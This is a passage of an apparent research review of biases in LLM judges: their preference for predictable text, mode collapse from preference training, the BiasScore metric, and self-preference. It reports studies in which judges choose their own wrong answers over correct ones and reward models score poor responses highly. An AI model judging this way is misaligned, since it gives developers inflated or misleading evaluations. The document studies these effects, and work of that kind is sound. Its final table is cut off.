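Zhang and colleagues then work out what happens when a developer trains a model on such ratings. The usual method maximises reward while penalising departures from the base model, with a coefficient β that sets the size of the penalty. In theory, the best possible model satisfies this relation:

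new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp( true usefulness / β )

When several responses are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. If α equals β, the power is 2, and a joke that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. This has the same effect as applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole responses. The estimates from HelpSteer can't go directly into this formula because they use the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the total for the response.

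The extreme result is mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same answer every time. In one example, a model asked five separate times for a joke about coffee told the same one each time, about a coffee that "got mugged". Prompting can undo some of this. Asking for several responses with their probabilities, instead of asking directly, made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

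Judges could learn the same preference from human ratings, as a further test by Zhang and colleagues hints. In UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, the preferred response was the more probable one in 57.5 to 60.2 percent of pairs, depending on the base model. In HelpSteer2, which people rated, the range was 56.2 to 60.8 percent. GPT-4 and the human raters favoured the more probable response about equally often, but the test did not match responses on correctness, so better responses may have been more probable in both datasets.

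### Models that are too varied

Mode collapse can be avoided. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures diversity by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical, or by their average similarity when outputs are longer. It divides the model's figure by the figure for people, so a ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself too much and a ratio below 1 means it varies too much.

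The tests covered four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen series. On survey questions, three of the four had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, meaning their answers typically resembled one another more than human answers did. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model's programs resembled one another less than human solutions did. Fine-tuning on human answers brought ratios closer to 1, whether they had started above or below it.

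Fine-tuning on too little data can leave a model either more or less predictable than the language it is learning. Skobelev and colleagues found both errors when they trained small models on artificial languages with known probabilities. A model that starts by spreading its probability over tokens the target language rarely uses can remain too varied until it has seen enough examples. They also prove that the difference in collision probability between model and target is at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, so the difference must shrink to zero as the model approaches the target.

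This is compatible with typicality bias. Training on more human answers brings a model closer to the variety of human answers, but training on more preference ratings does not remove a bias in the ratings. Variety is only indirect evidence about perplexity, because a model could give the same unusual answer every time.

### Why low perplexity is not quality

Early text generators often searched for the most probable continuation instead of sampling. Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2020 that this search produces dull, repetitive text that is much more probable than human writing. That same year, Hugh Zhang and colleagues confirmed in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* that very likely text is often surprisingly poor, which they called the likelihood trap. One reason is that people usually write to tell readers something they could not have guessed.

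The problem persists with newer models. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal activations to make them write about chosen topics, which often made the output repetitive. An LLM judge's fluency scores correlated more closely with the share of distinct words in a text than with perplexity. As with the diffusion models, repetition lowered perplexity without improving the text, and fluent but complex text could have high perplexity.

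Within ordinary prose, people seem to prefer slightly more predictable text. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected human ratings of 100 stories by people and 100 by LLMs, and computed each story's perplexity under the base version of Llama 3 8B. Stories with lower perplexity tended to get higher ratings, but the relationship was weak. The strongest correlations were −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration, so perplexity accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in those ratings. Each story had only about two raters, so noise probably weakened the measured correlations. Among the LLM stories alone, no correlation with perplexity exceeded 0.2 in size.

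### Overlap with pretraining corpora

Few studies have directly measured how closely generated text resembles pretraining data, and the ones that have disagree about the effect of post-training.

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, built a searchable corpus of about 600 billion tokens to stand in for the pretraining data of the models they tested. It contains web pages, books, news, papers and Reddit posts, nearly all written before 2023. They then had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same human-written openings. For each word of a continuation, they found the longest sequence starting at that word that also appears in the corpus, and averaged the lengths.

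In all five genres, human text overlapped most with the corpus and post-trained models' text overlapped least. For fiction, the average matching sequence was 10.3 words long for humans, 6.8 for base models and 5.2 for post-trained models. The human figure is inflated because the corpus contains some of the sources the human texts were taken from, and probably many of the texts themselves. For opinion pieces, where this problem is smaller, the averages were 6.1, 5.1 and 4.8 words.

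The comparison between base and post-trained models is more informative, but the prompts differed. Base models received 75 to 100 tokens of the original text, while post-trained models received a task description and only about the first 50 tokens. The longer excerpt may have helped base models continue a text they had memorised.

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, found the opposite with older models such as ChatGPT and LLaMA 2 Chat. Their Creativity Index is higher when less of a text's wording appears in a large web corpus. Professional authors scored 66.2 percent higher than LLMs on average, and training on human preferences increased this overlap, lowering the models' scores by 30.1 percent. Lu and colleagues removed from the corpus any documents that copied or quoted the human texts, which probably explains why human writing looked so much more original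 than in the later study.

Removing copies of human texts cannot explain why the two studies disagree about post-training. Training methods changed between them, and other evidence on newer models supports Anand and colleagues' finding. *ParaPO* (2025) measured how much of a model's creative writing consists of eleven-word sequences found in existing text. The overlap was 16.8 for a version of Tulu 3 trained only on example answers and 8.7 for the fully post-trained version.

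*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) found extreme cases that averages don't show. A few answers to ordinary requests consisted almost entirely of text already online, often combined from several sources.

Text can become more predictable while resembling pretraining data less. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, the models mostly named a few, such as California and Texas. Their answers were easy to predict, but the distribution was much narrower than that of state names in RedPajama, an open pretraining corpus. Similarly, newer post-trained models may write prose that other models predict easily while copying fewer long phrases from the web. But searching for exact matches would miss a new sentence in a common style, so such prose may still resemble pretraining data in subtler ways.

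## Studies comparing LLM and human ratings at different levels of perplexity

Language models usually find generated text easier to predict than human text. This inflates their ratings of generated text only if they reward predictability more than they should. Three papers first published in 2024 tested whether they do by comparing LLM judges with human raters. The judges, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are several generations old, so the effects may differ in size for current models, but later studies reuse the papers' methods and test their explanations.

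In all three studies, the researchers compared how closely an LLM judge's ratings follow a text's predictability with how closely human ratings do. They used existing texts and did not change how predictable any text was, so their results cannot show that predictability itself raises a score.

### Familiarity bias in ratings of summaries

Stureborg and colleagues used SummEval, a dataset in which 16 systems each summarise the same 100 news articles. Experts rated every summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. SummEval came out in 2021, before GPT-4 existed, so GPT-4 could not have been favouring its own summaries.

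Stureborg and colleagues grouped the summaries by GPT-4's rating and averaged the perplexity of each group, then did the same with the experts' ratings. The table compares summaries rated 2 with those rated 5, because GPT-4 never gave a 1 for coherence or fluency.

| Quality | GPT-4 gave 2 | GPT-4 gave 5 | Experts gave 2 | Experts gave 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.15 | 5.34 | 6.80 | 6.36 |
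| Relevance | 7.53 | 5.51 | 7.14 | 6.26 |
| Consistency | 7.61 | 6.06 | 7.42 | 6.43 |
| Fluency | 7.45 | 6.01 | 7.71 | 6.39 |

For coherence, perplexity differed by 2.81 between GPT-4's low and high ratings and by 0.44 between the experts'. In nats per token, the difference was about six times as large for GPT-4. For fluency, the differences were nearly the same, at 1.44 for GPT-4 and 1.32 for the experts. Awkward sentences are hard to predict, so it makes sense that the experts' fluency ratings followed perplexity fairly closely. Their ratings of the other three qualities followed it less closely than their fluency ratings did, while GPT-4's followed it at least as closely.

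These averages depend partly on how each rater uses the scale. Suppose that two raters' opinions are equally correlated with perplexity, but one gives a 5 to the best half of the summaries and the other only to the best tenth. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average perplexity of the summaries given a 5 will be about 2.2 times as far from the overall average for the strict rater as for the lenient one. GPT-4 may well have been the stricter rater, since in a related experiment it often gave low scores for consistency while the experts mostly gave a 4 or 5. But strictness should have the opposite effect at the bottom of the scale, because a lenient rater gives a 2 only to especially bad summaries. The summaries GPT-4 rated low still had higher perplexity than those the experts rated low on every quality except fluency, so strictness probably does not explain the whole difference.

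Random error in the experts' ratings could also weaken their relationship with perplexity, but GPT-4's ratings were noisy too. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.659 among the experts and 0.587 across repeated ratings by GPT-4.

GPT-4 also tended to give lower ratings to summaries of articles with higher perplexity, although the article's perplexity should not matter. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 2 for coherence came from articles with a mean perplexity of 8.32, compared with 6.51 for those it rated 5. For the experts' ratings, the figures were 7.67 and 7.63. Every system summarised every article, and the experts did not find summaries of predictable articles more coherent, so differences in summary quality probably do not explain the pattern. Predictable articles may lead to predictable summaries, especially when a system copies sentences,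 or GPT-4 may give higher ratings when the whole prompt is easy to predict. However, there were only 100 articles, so a few unusual ones could have had a large influence.

In another test, Stureborg and colleagues removed the article from the prompt. Nobody can judge a summary's relevance without the article, yet GPT-3.5-Turbo's relevance ratings had a rank correlation of 0.183 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.330 with the article included. The model must have relied on features of the summary alone. Predictability could be one of them, but so could length or polished phrasing.

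Both comparisons used the same perplexities, which came from text-davinci-003 rather than GPT-4, so errors in them would not by themselves make GPT-4 look more biased than the experts. But the results can't distinguish text familiar to GPT-4 in particular from text that almost any language model would predict well, such as short sentences of common words.

### BiasScore, a measure of likelihood bias

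A correlation across all texts avoids the problem of comparing groups of different sizes. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, proposed one that they call BiasScore. They calculate two numbers for each text:

likelihood score = log P( output | input, task description )

unfairness score = judge's score − human score

The judge's and the humans' scores are first rescaled to have the same mean and range, and then each text's human score is subtracted from the judge's score. BiasScore is the rank correlation between this difference and the text's likelihood, across all texts. It is positive if the judge tends to rate likely text higher than people do and unlikely text lower.

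Ohi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B on two tasks. The first was data-to-text, in which a system turns database entries into English sentences. People had scored 2,846 outputs on five criteria. The second was grammatical error correction, for which people had scored 4,221 corrected sentences for grammar and fluency. The researchers kept a fifth of each dataset for testing.

Both judges had positive BiasScores on every criterion. With all criteria combined, GPT-3.5's BiasScore was 0.38 on data-to-text and 0.43 on grammar correction, while Llama 2's was 0.17 on data-to-text and 0.21 on grammar correction.

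In data-to-text, the bias was stronger for relevance (0.43 for GPT-3.5 and 0.28 for Llama 2) than for fluency (0.26 and 0.20). Ohi and colleagues suggest that this is because likelihood is a better guide to fluency than to relevance. Likelihood depends largely on the output and fluency depends only on it, while relevance also depends on whether the output matches the input. This explanation agrees with the SummEval results, in which GPT-4 and the experts differed least on fluency. But GPT-3.5's highest BiasScore was 0.46 for grammar, which also depends mainly on the output, so the explanation does not fit both tasks.

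Length may explain part of the pattern. Ohi and colleagues sum the log-probabilities of the tokens without dividing by the number of tokens, so longer outputs nearly always have lower likelihood scores. In data-to-text, outputs are usually long because they have many facts to report. A judge that rated outputs with many facts lower than people did would get a positive BiasScore even if wording had no effect on its ratings. The gap would probably be largest for relevance and data coverage, which had the two highest BiasScores for both judges. However, LLM judges often favour long text, which would lower BiasScore.

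Ohi and colleagues could not obtain likelihoods from GPT-3.5, so they used Llama 2's likelihoods for both judges. GPT-3.5 still had about twice Llama 2's BiasScore on both tasks. If each judge favoured text to which it assigned high likelihood itself, Llama 2's likelihoods should predict Llama 2's errors best. GPT-3.5 may have had a much stronger bias that was detectable even with another model's likelihoods. Alternatively, both judges may have overrated features that most models predict easily, such as plain wording.

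### How to interpret a BiasScore

To illustrate the measure, Ohi and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that gives random scores and has a BiasScore of zero. This is correct only if human ratings are unrelated to likelihood. If the judge's and the humans' scores have the same spread, and ordinary correlation stands in for rank correlation, then:

BiasScore ≈ (J − H) / √(2 − 2A)

J is the correlation between the judge's scores and likelihood, H is the same correlation for human scores, and A is the correlation between the two sets of scores. For a random judge, J and A are both zero, so BiasScore is −H/√2. If people mildly prefer likely text and H is 0.3, the random judge's BiasScore is −0.21. The judge appears biased against likely text because its scores don't rise with likelihood as human scores do. Randomness in a judge's scores therefore tends to hide a familiarity bias when people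 also prefer likely text.

Noise in the human scores has the opposite effect. Suppose that true quality has a correlation of 0.4 with likelihood, and that likelihood itself affects neither the judge's scores nor the human scores. If the judge's scores correlate at 0.9 with quality and the human scores at 0.6, J is 0.36, H is 0.24 and A is 0.54. BiasScore is then about 0.13, even though the judge is unbiased and differs from the human raters only in being more accurate.

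This could account for some of Llama 2's BiasScores, but probably not for GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5's scores on data-to-text had a correlation of 0.48 with human scores, so by the formula, its BiasScore of 0.38 means that J exceeded H by about 0.39. Even if GPT-3.5 measured quality perfectly, better accuracy alone could produce that gap only if true quality had a correlation of at least 0.75 with likelihood.

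The top of the scale is also misleading. Ohi and colleagues describe a BiasScore of 1 as strong bias, but a metric that used only likelihood would score just √((1 − H)/2), which is 0.5 if H is 0.5, so a BiasScore of 0.4 is not a small bias. *ContrastScore* (Wang, Larionov and colleagues, 2025) measured BiasScore for likelihood-only metrics, using Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, and found values from 0.35 to 0.40 for summaries and from 0.21 to 0.46 for translations. GPT-3.5's BiasScores of 0.38 and 0.43 are about as high. However, the tasks were different, and BiasScore also depends on agreement with people, so GPT-3.5 was not necessarily scoring by likelihood alone.

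### Correcting the judge with biased examples

Ohi and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias by changing the examples in the judge's prompt. They rescaled the likelihood and unfairness scores of the training outputs to run from −1 to 1 with a mean of 0, then took the absolute value of their sum. This value is highest for likely outputs that the judge overrated and unlikely outputs that it underrated. They put the eight outputs with the highest values in the prompt, along with their human scores. The original prompt also had eight examples, chosen at random, so the number of examples does not explain the improvement.

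| Task | Judge | BiasScore before | BiasScore after | Correlation with people before | Correlation with people after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | GPT-3.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Data-to-text | Llama 2 13B | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Grammar correction | GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Grammar correction | Llama 2 13B | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The correction nearly eliminated Llama 2's bias on data-to-text but had a small effect elsewhere. The reductions on grammar correction could be due to chance, and those on data-to-text were just short of statistical significance.

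Agreement with people improved in every row, even where the bias did not fall. On data-to-text fluency, GPT-3.5's BiasScore rose from 0.26 to 0.29, while its correlation with human scores rose from 0.41 to 0.55. The examples were cases that the judge had scored inaccurately, and including the correct scores could help it match the human raters' standards in general.

One output shows how hard it can be to tell bias from strictness. The database entry listed Fawkham as the city of the company MotorSport Vision, and the system wrote "The Motor sport of Vision is in Fawkham." This was among the least likely outputs, ranking 541st of 568. People gave it 85 out of 100 for fluency, while Llama 2 gave it 2.46 out of 5 before the correction and 4.32 after. Ohi and colleagues attribute the first score to likelihood bias, but the sentence garbles the company's name, and a careful editor might also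 have given it a low score.

### Familiarity as an explanation of self-preference

Wataoka and colleagues tested whether LLM judges prefer their own answers because the text is familiar to them. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. Eight of the chatbots, including GPT-4, also served as judges.

GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference. Its score of 0.52, given earlier, is the difference between two rates of agreement with people. GPT-4 agreed with them in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where people preferred its answer, but in only 118 of the 278 where people preferred the other answer.

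Overall, GPT-4 chose its own answer in 2,012 of the 2,238 pairs (1,852 + 160), or 89.9 percent, compared with 87.6 percent for people, a difference of only 2.3 percentage points. The measure is still high because people preferred the other answer in only 278 pairs, and GPT-4 chose its own in 160 of them. A judge that ignored the text and chose GPT-4's answer at random 87.6 percent of the time would score 0.752 (0.876 − 0.124) while favouring GPT-4 no more than people did. The score of 0.520 shows that GPT-4 often failed to recognise when its answer was worse, but it does not show how much its ratings would inflate GPT-4's overall result.

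To test the role of familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues calculated the perplexity of both answers in each pair, given the question. They sorted the pairs into bins by the difference between the two perplexities, then measured how often the LLM judge and people chose answer A in each bin. If the judge's rate changes more from bin to bin than the human rate, its choices depend more on perplexity than people's do.

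Four of the six judges in this analysis gave ratings that followed perplexity more closely than human ratings did. These four were early open chatbots: two versions of Vicuna, Koala-13b and Open Assistant's oasst-pythia-12b. The other two, Dolly and StableLM, showed a weaker pattern or none.

Wataoka and colleagues then separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that did not. At a given difference in perplexity, each of the same four judges was about as likely to choose an answer whether or not it had written it. Every judge's own answers also had lower average perplexity than other models' answers. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that the underlying bias is towards familiar text, and that self-preference arises because a model's own text is familiar to it.

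This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it has several gaps. The most serious is that the perplexity analysis leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference. A revised version from 2025 adds judges from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 series, and all of their ratings tracked perplexity more closely than human ratings did. The familiarity bias therefore seems less likely to be peculiar to early chatbots. But Chatbot Arena had no human votes on these models' own answers, so the additional results don't show whether familiarity causes self-preference.

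The judges in the main analysis do not fit the explanation well either. Oasst-pythia-12b's judgments tracked perplexity more closely than people's did, and its own answers had lower perplexity for it than other models' answers. It should therefore have favoured its own answers, but its self-preference was slightly negative. Vicuna-7b's judgments were about as strongly related to perplexity, yet it showed almost no self-preference. The measure of self-preference may partly explain these results, since it depends heavily on how often people prefer a model's answers.

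The overlap of the curves is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the curves show how often the judge chose an answer, not whether human voters agreed. Suppose a weak model's answers are worse than other answers with the same perplexity. A fair judge would choose them less often. If the weak model is the judge and chooses them equally often, the curves overlap perfectly even though it is overrating its own answers.

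Noise in human votes could explain some of the difference between LLM judges and people. Suppose at a certain difference in perplexity, careful voters would choose the more predictable answer 70 percent of the time, but 30 percent of all votes are arbitrary. People as a whole would then choose it 64 percent of the time (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 50), so a judge that matched the careful voters would look biased toward predictable text.

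Differences in taste have a similar effect, even if everyone votes carefully. When 60 percent of people prefer an answer, a judge that sides with the majority will choose it every time. Its choices will therefore favor anything people mildly prefer, including predictability, more strongly than individual votes do. A fairer test would compare the judge with the majority vote of many people on each pair of answers, but a vote in Chatbot Arena comes from one user.

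The bins do not hold length constant either, so a preference for long answers could look like a preference for familiar text.

Wataoka and colleagues suggest two reasons why judges might prefer familiar text. The first is that high-perplexity answers may concern subjects on which a judge has little knowledge. This would not easily explain GPT-4's results, because it had more knowledge than the other judges but the strongest self-preference. In individual cases, they found that GPT-4's preferences often concerned style, such as stating a caveat before answering, rather than factual errors. They therefore suggest that GPT-4 favours answers that follow the policies it learned in training. If so, predictability might only be correlated with the cause of the preference.

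Later work has given this explanation mixed support. Awuni and colleagues found that accounting for likelihood reduced a judge's estimated preference for its own model family by 61 percent. But Nik Khah and Bahreini found that post-training made a model's writing more predictable while barely changing how much the model preferred predictable writing.

### Judging across languages

Comparing languages is another way to test the effect of familiarity, because some contribute much more text to pretraining than others. *Fairness or Fluency?* describes a test in which judges compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same multiple-choice question. The answers came from a professionally translated exam in English and 14 other languages. Because the correct answer is known, the test does not depend on human ratings.

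When the question was in English, most judges favoured English answers, even though the prompt told them to ignore the language. To find out whether perplexity explained this, the researchers fitted two linear models to the strength of the judge's preference:

preference = a + b × difference in log perplexity

preference = a + b × difference in log perplexity + effect of the language pair

Exam answers are often terse, and a chatbot would normally phrase them differently. To account for this when measuring perplexity, the researchers collected each judge's natural reply to the question and had GPT-4.1 rewrite the exam answer in the same style. They then calculated perplexity only over the words that stated the answer.

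LLM judges had a weak tendency to choose the more predictable answer (the correlation of −0.3 to −0.4 mentioned earlier), but they still preferred English answers when perplexity was equal. M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained for multilingual judging, favoured a correct English answer more strongly when the incorrect answer was in Chinese than when it was in English, even when the difference in perplexity was the same. Adding language as a variable to the statistical model improved its predictions most for languages with little online text, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese.

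The remaining effect of language may still reflect familiarity that perplexity did not capture. The researchers acknowledge that errors in their perplexities would make language look more important than it is. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* that models split text in less common languages into more tokens, which spreads the surprise over more pieces. They found that for translations of the same text in 23 languages, the average surprise per token was nearly constant, while the total surprise varied by a factor of 2.6. Perplexity is a per-token measure, so it probably understates how unfamiliar Yoruba is to a judge.

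Zhou and colleagues also found the opposite bias when they asked judges to score each response separately. The judges saw the same questions and responses in 23 languages, professionally translated. Four of the judges were LLMs prompted to give scores, and another four were reward models, which developers train on human or machine preferences to give a response a single score. Both kinds gave higher scores in languages with less online text. Hindi and Hebrew tended to score highest, and English, French and Italian lowest. The difference for the LLM judges was about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale.

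Zhou and colleagues estimated how much of each language was in the models' pretraining data from its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of that data. For the reward models, the rank correlation between that share and the average score was −0.81. The relationship was somewhat weaker but still clear for two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. In one example, a reward model scored a poor response −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian.

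Within a single language, the results were closer to a familiarity bias. On chat questions, responses that were less predictable to the model mostly got lower scores, although better responses may also have been more predictable. On other tasks, whether less predictable responses scored higher or lower depended on the task and the reward model. Total surprisal also rises with length, so long responses could have influenced these results.

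A judge may therefore score an unfamiliar language generously while still preferring predictable responses within that language. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models have a less strict idea of good writing in languages they know less well. That could also explain why judges favour English in direct comparisons but not in separate ratings. However, *Fairness or Fluency?* cites earlier studies that found lower separate ratings for languages with less online text. In this study, a greater share of the pretraining data did not lead to higher scores.

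### Ratings and overlap with the pretraining corpus

No published study appears to directly compare an LLM judge's ratings with how much the texts overlap with the judge's known pretraining corpus. The claim that judges favour text resembling their pretraining data therefore relies on perplexity as an indirect measure, which also reflects post-training, simplicity and length.

The closest work is *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), in which 26 professional writers closely read passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and passages by two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2. The writers made 8,618 judgements of whether individual expressions made sense, fitted the context and seemed original. Because both models' training data is public, Saakyan and colleagues could calculate each expression's novelty from how often its word sequences occur there.

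Expressions with rarer wording were more likely to count as creative, and the odds roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in novelty. But the most novel quarter of expressions were not rated as creative in about 91 percent of judgements. In the models' writing, novel expressions were also less likely to fit their context. An ideal judge would therefore reward some unusual wording and penalise much of the rest.

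Saakyan and colleagues also tested LLMs as judges, separately from their analysis of overlap. They asked models such as GPT-5 to find the expressions that the writers considered original. GPT-5's F1 score, which accounts for both missed expressions and wrong ones, was about 41 out of 100, compared with 10 for random guesses. It scored only about 14 at finding expressions that did not fit their context. GPT-5's pretraining data is not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether its errors depend on overlap.

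Researchers could run the missing test on the same material by asking OLMo-2 to rate the expressions, subtracting the writers' ratings and checking whether the difference grows with overlap between the expression and OLMo-2's corpus. They would also need to control for perplexity. If overlap still predicted overrating among equally predictable expressions, that would be evidence that resemblance to pretraining data raises OLMo-2's ratings independently of perplexity.

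Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, asked 13 LLM judges whether users' requests were safe, then added an explanation of the slang or events in each request. Judges changed their verdicts less often when the words in the request were common in FineWeb, a large collection of web text for pretraining. Exposure to words in pretraining seems to make a judge's verdicts firmer, perhaps because it has already learned what they mean. But a firmer verdict can be favourable or unfavourable, so this is not evidence that judges prefer familiar text.

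*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) concerns fine-tuning rather than pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma, an open Google model, on 480 essays and had it score English essays by writers with 11 different first languages. They compared essays that human examiners had placed in the same grade band. If exposure raised scores, language groups with more training essays should have received higher scores. Instead, the correlation between the number of training essays and the scores was −0.43, though with only 11 groups this could easily be due to chance. For example, German speakers, with 26 training essays, received relatively high scores, while Korean speakers, with 56, received relatively low ones.

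## Tests on tasks with checkable answers

Predictable text may score well simply because it is good. Human ratings only partly remove this problem, known as the quality confound.

Mathematics, code and some instructions allow a cleaner test because responses can be checked without relying on anyone's taste in prose. A numerical answer can be compared with the known solution, a program can be run against its tests, and a short script can check whether a reply contains a comma. If a judge prefers a wrong answer to a right one, correctness cannot explain the preference.

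Most studies of this kind measure self-preference rather than familiarity. They are relevant because Wataoka and colleagues proposed that familiarity causes self-preference, and because the studies show how much apparent bias can come from other causes.

### Justified and harmful self-preference

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compare their own answers with those of seven other models, from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The tasks were the 500 problems of MATH500, 1,000 questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and the short Python exercises of MBPP+. Each model judged every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

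Models that solved more problems were also better judges. On pairs with exactly one right answer, the correlation between a model's accuracy as a judge and its accuracy at the task was 0.80 for MATH500, 0.71 for MMLU and 0.90 for MBPP+. Stronger models also chose their own answers more often, and those choices were usually correct. On MATH500 pairs with exactly one right answer, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, it was right about 97 percent of the time.

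This does not show that the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones, because a strong model that always chose its own answers over those of weak opponents would be right nearly every time. Chen, Wei and colleagues therefore looked separately at the pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. Choosing its own answer in such a pair is harmful self-preference. The table gives its rate, in percent, for the smallest and largest judges in each family.

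| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.7 | 30.1 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.3 | 73.4 | 44.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.5 | 47.6 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 63.6 | 46.9 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57.5 | 53.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.2 | 73.5 | 62.7 |

Across all 11 judges, harmful self-preference tended to rise with ability on MATH500 and MMLU, and less clearly on MBPP+. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but more often favored the ones they made. The trend was clear in the Qwen family, but Llama's rate on MATH500 hardly changed with size, and Gemma's rate on code fell slightly.

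The highest figure is also based on little data. Qwen2.5-72B's 86.2 percent is an average over seven opponents. Against five of them the rate was exactly 100 percent, probably because each gave only a handful of right answers to questions Qwen got wrong. GPT-4o gave more, and against it the rate was 53.3 percent.

On MMLU, the opponent mattered even more. When its own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own in every pair against Llama-3.2-1B, but in only 20.7 percent of pairs against GPT-4o. A likely reason is that the answer key covers only the final letter, while the judge also reads the explanation. A very small model will sometimes guess the right letter and justify it badly. A judge that rejects that answer is wrong by the key, but not necessarily because it prefers its own writing.

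### Gold judgments as a stand-in for quality

Open-ended tasks have no answer key. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replaced it with a vote by three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which they call gold judgments. They used 500 items each from AlpacaEval (general instructions), a German-to-English translation set and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Their measure of bias is a difference between two win rates:

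bias = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold win rate for the same answers

For instance, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B in 52.3 percent of pairs. The gold judges put Qwen's win rate at 54.5 percent, so by this measure Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. Comparing Qwen's judgments with Llama's instead would make Qwen look biased, because Llama put Qwen's win rate at only 50.0 percent.

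Larger models showed less bias. In comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B, the bias was 41.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B. This seems to contradict the finding that stronger models defend their mistakes more often, but the two measures answer different questions. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the difference in win rates into two parts:

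bias = (1 − a) × h − a × (1 − l)

Here a is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer should win. The judge picks its own answer in a share h of the pairs where that answer should lose, and in a share l of the pairs where it should win.

A strong judge might deserve to win 80 percent of pairs, vote for itself in 80 percent of the pairs it deserves to lose, and vote for itself in 90 percent of those it deserves to win. Its bias would be 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 points. A weak model that deserves to win 10 percent of pairs and judges by flipping a coin would have a bias of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 40 points, even though its votes are random. The result for Qwen2.5-0.5B is about what random voting would produce.

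The gold judgments are imperfect. On 100 items, they gave the larger of two Llama models a win rate of 66 percent, close to the 63 percent from human annotators. But the gold judges and the annotators agreed on only 74 of the items, and unrelated verdicts with the same win rates would agree on about 54. A more basic limitation is that the gold judges are also language models. If they and the judge being tested all overrate text that language models find predictable, their win rates are inflated in the same way, and the inflation largely cancels out. The measure can therefore detect a judge's preference for its own style, but not a preference it shares with the gold judges.

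In a further experiment, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same style. In the attractive style, Llama-3.1-8B's bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. This fits the familiarity hypothesis, since the same model had now worded both answers, but it fits self-recognition equally well. Rewriting may also have made the answers more equal in quality, which would lower the score of a judge that guesses.

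Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same chat dataset and measured biases of 2.1 and 1.1 points toward the models' own answers. The developers' own post-trained versions, which had different training data, had biases of 6.1 and 7.6 points. Sharing data probably made the two models' answers more alike, so each had less of a distinct style to prefer when judging. Some bias was present before post-training. In one comparison, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B had a bias of 25.6 points, compared with 0.2 for the post-trained version, though the base model may have been a worse judge.

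### How hard questions produce apparent self-preference

Harmful self-preference can only occur on questions the judge answered wrongly, and these are mostly questions that are hard for it. A judge that cannot solve a question may also be unable to tell reliably which of two answers is right. If it guesses, it will pick its own wrong answer over a right one half the time, and it would pick another model's wrong answer just as often.

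Roytburg and colleagues corrected for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge compares each of them with the same opponent's right answer, and the excess is the difference:

excess = P( vote for own wrong answer ) − P( vote for another model's wrong answer )

On open-ended tasks, "wrong" means the gold judges preferred the opponent. The results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, with Llama-3.1-70B as the opponent, show how much the correction matters. The rates are average vote probabilities, in percent.

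| Judge | Own inferior answer | Other models' inferior answers | Excess |
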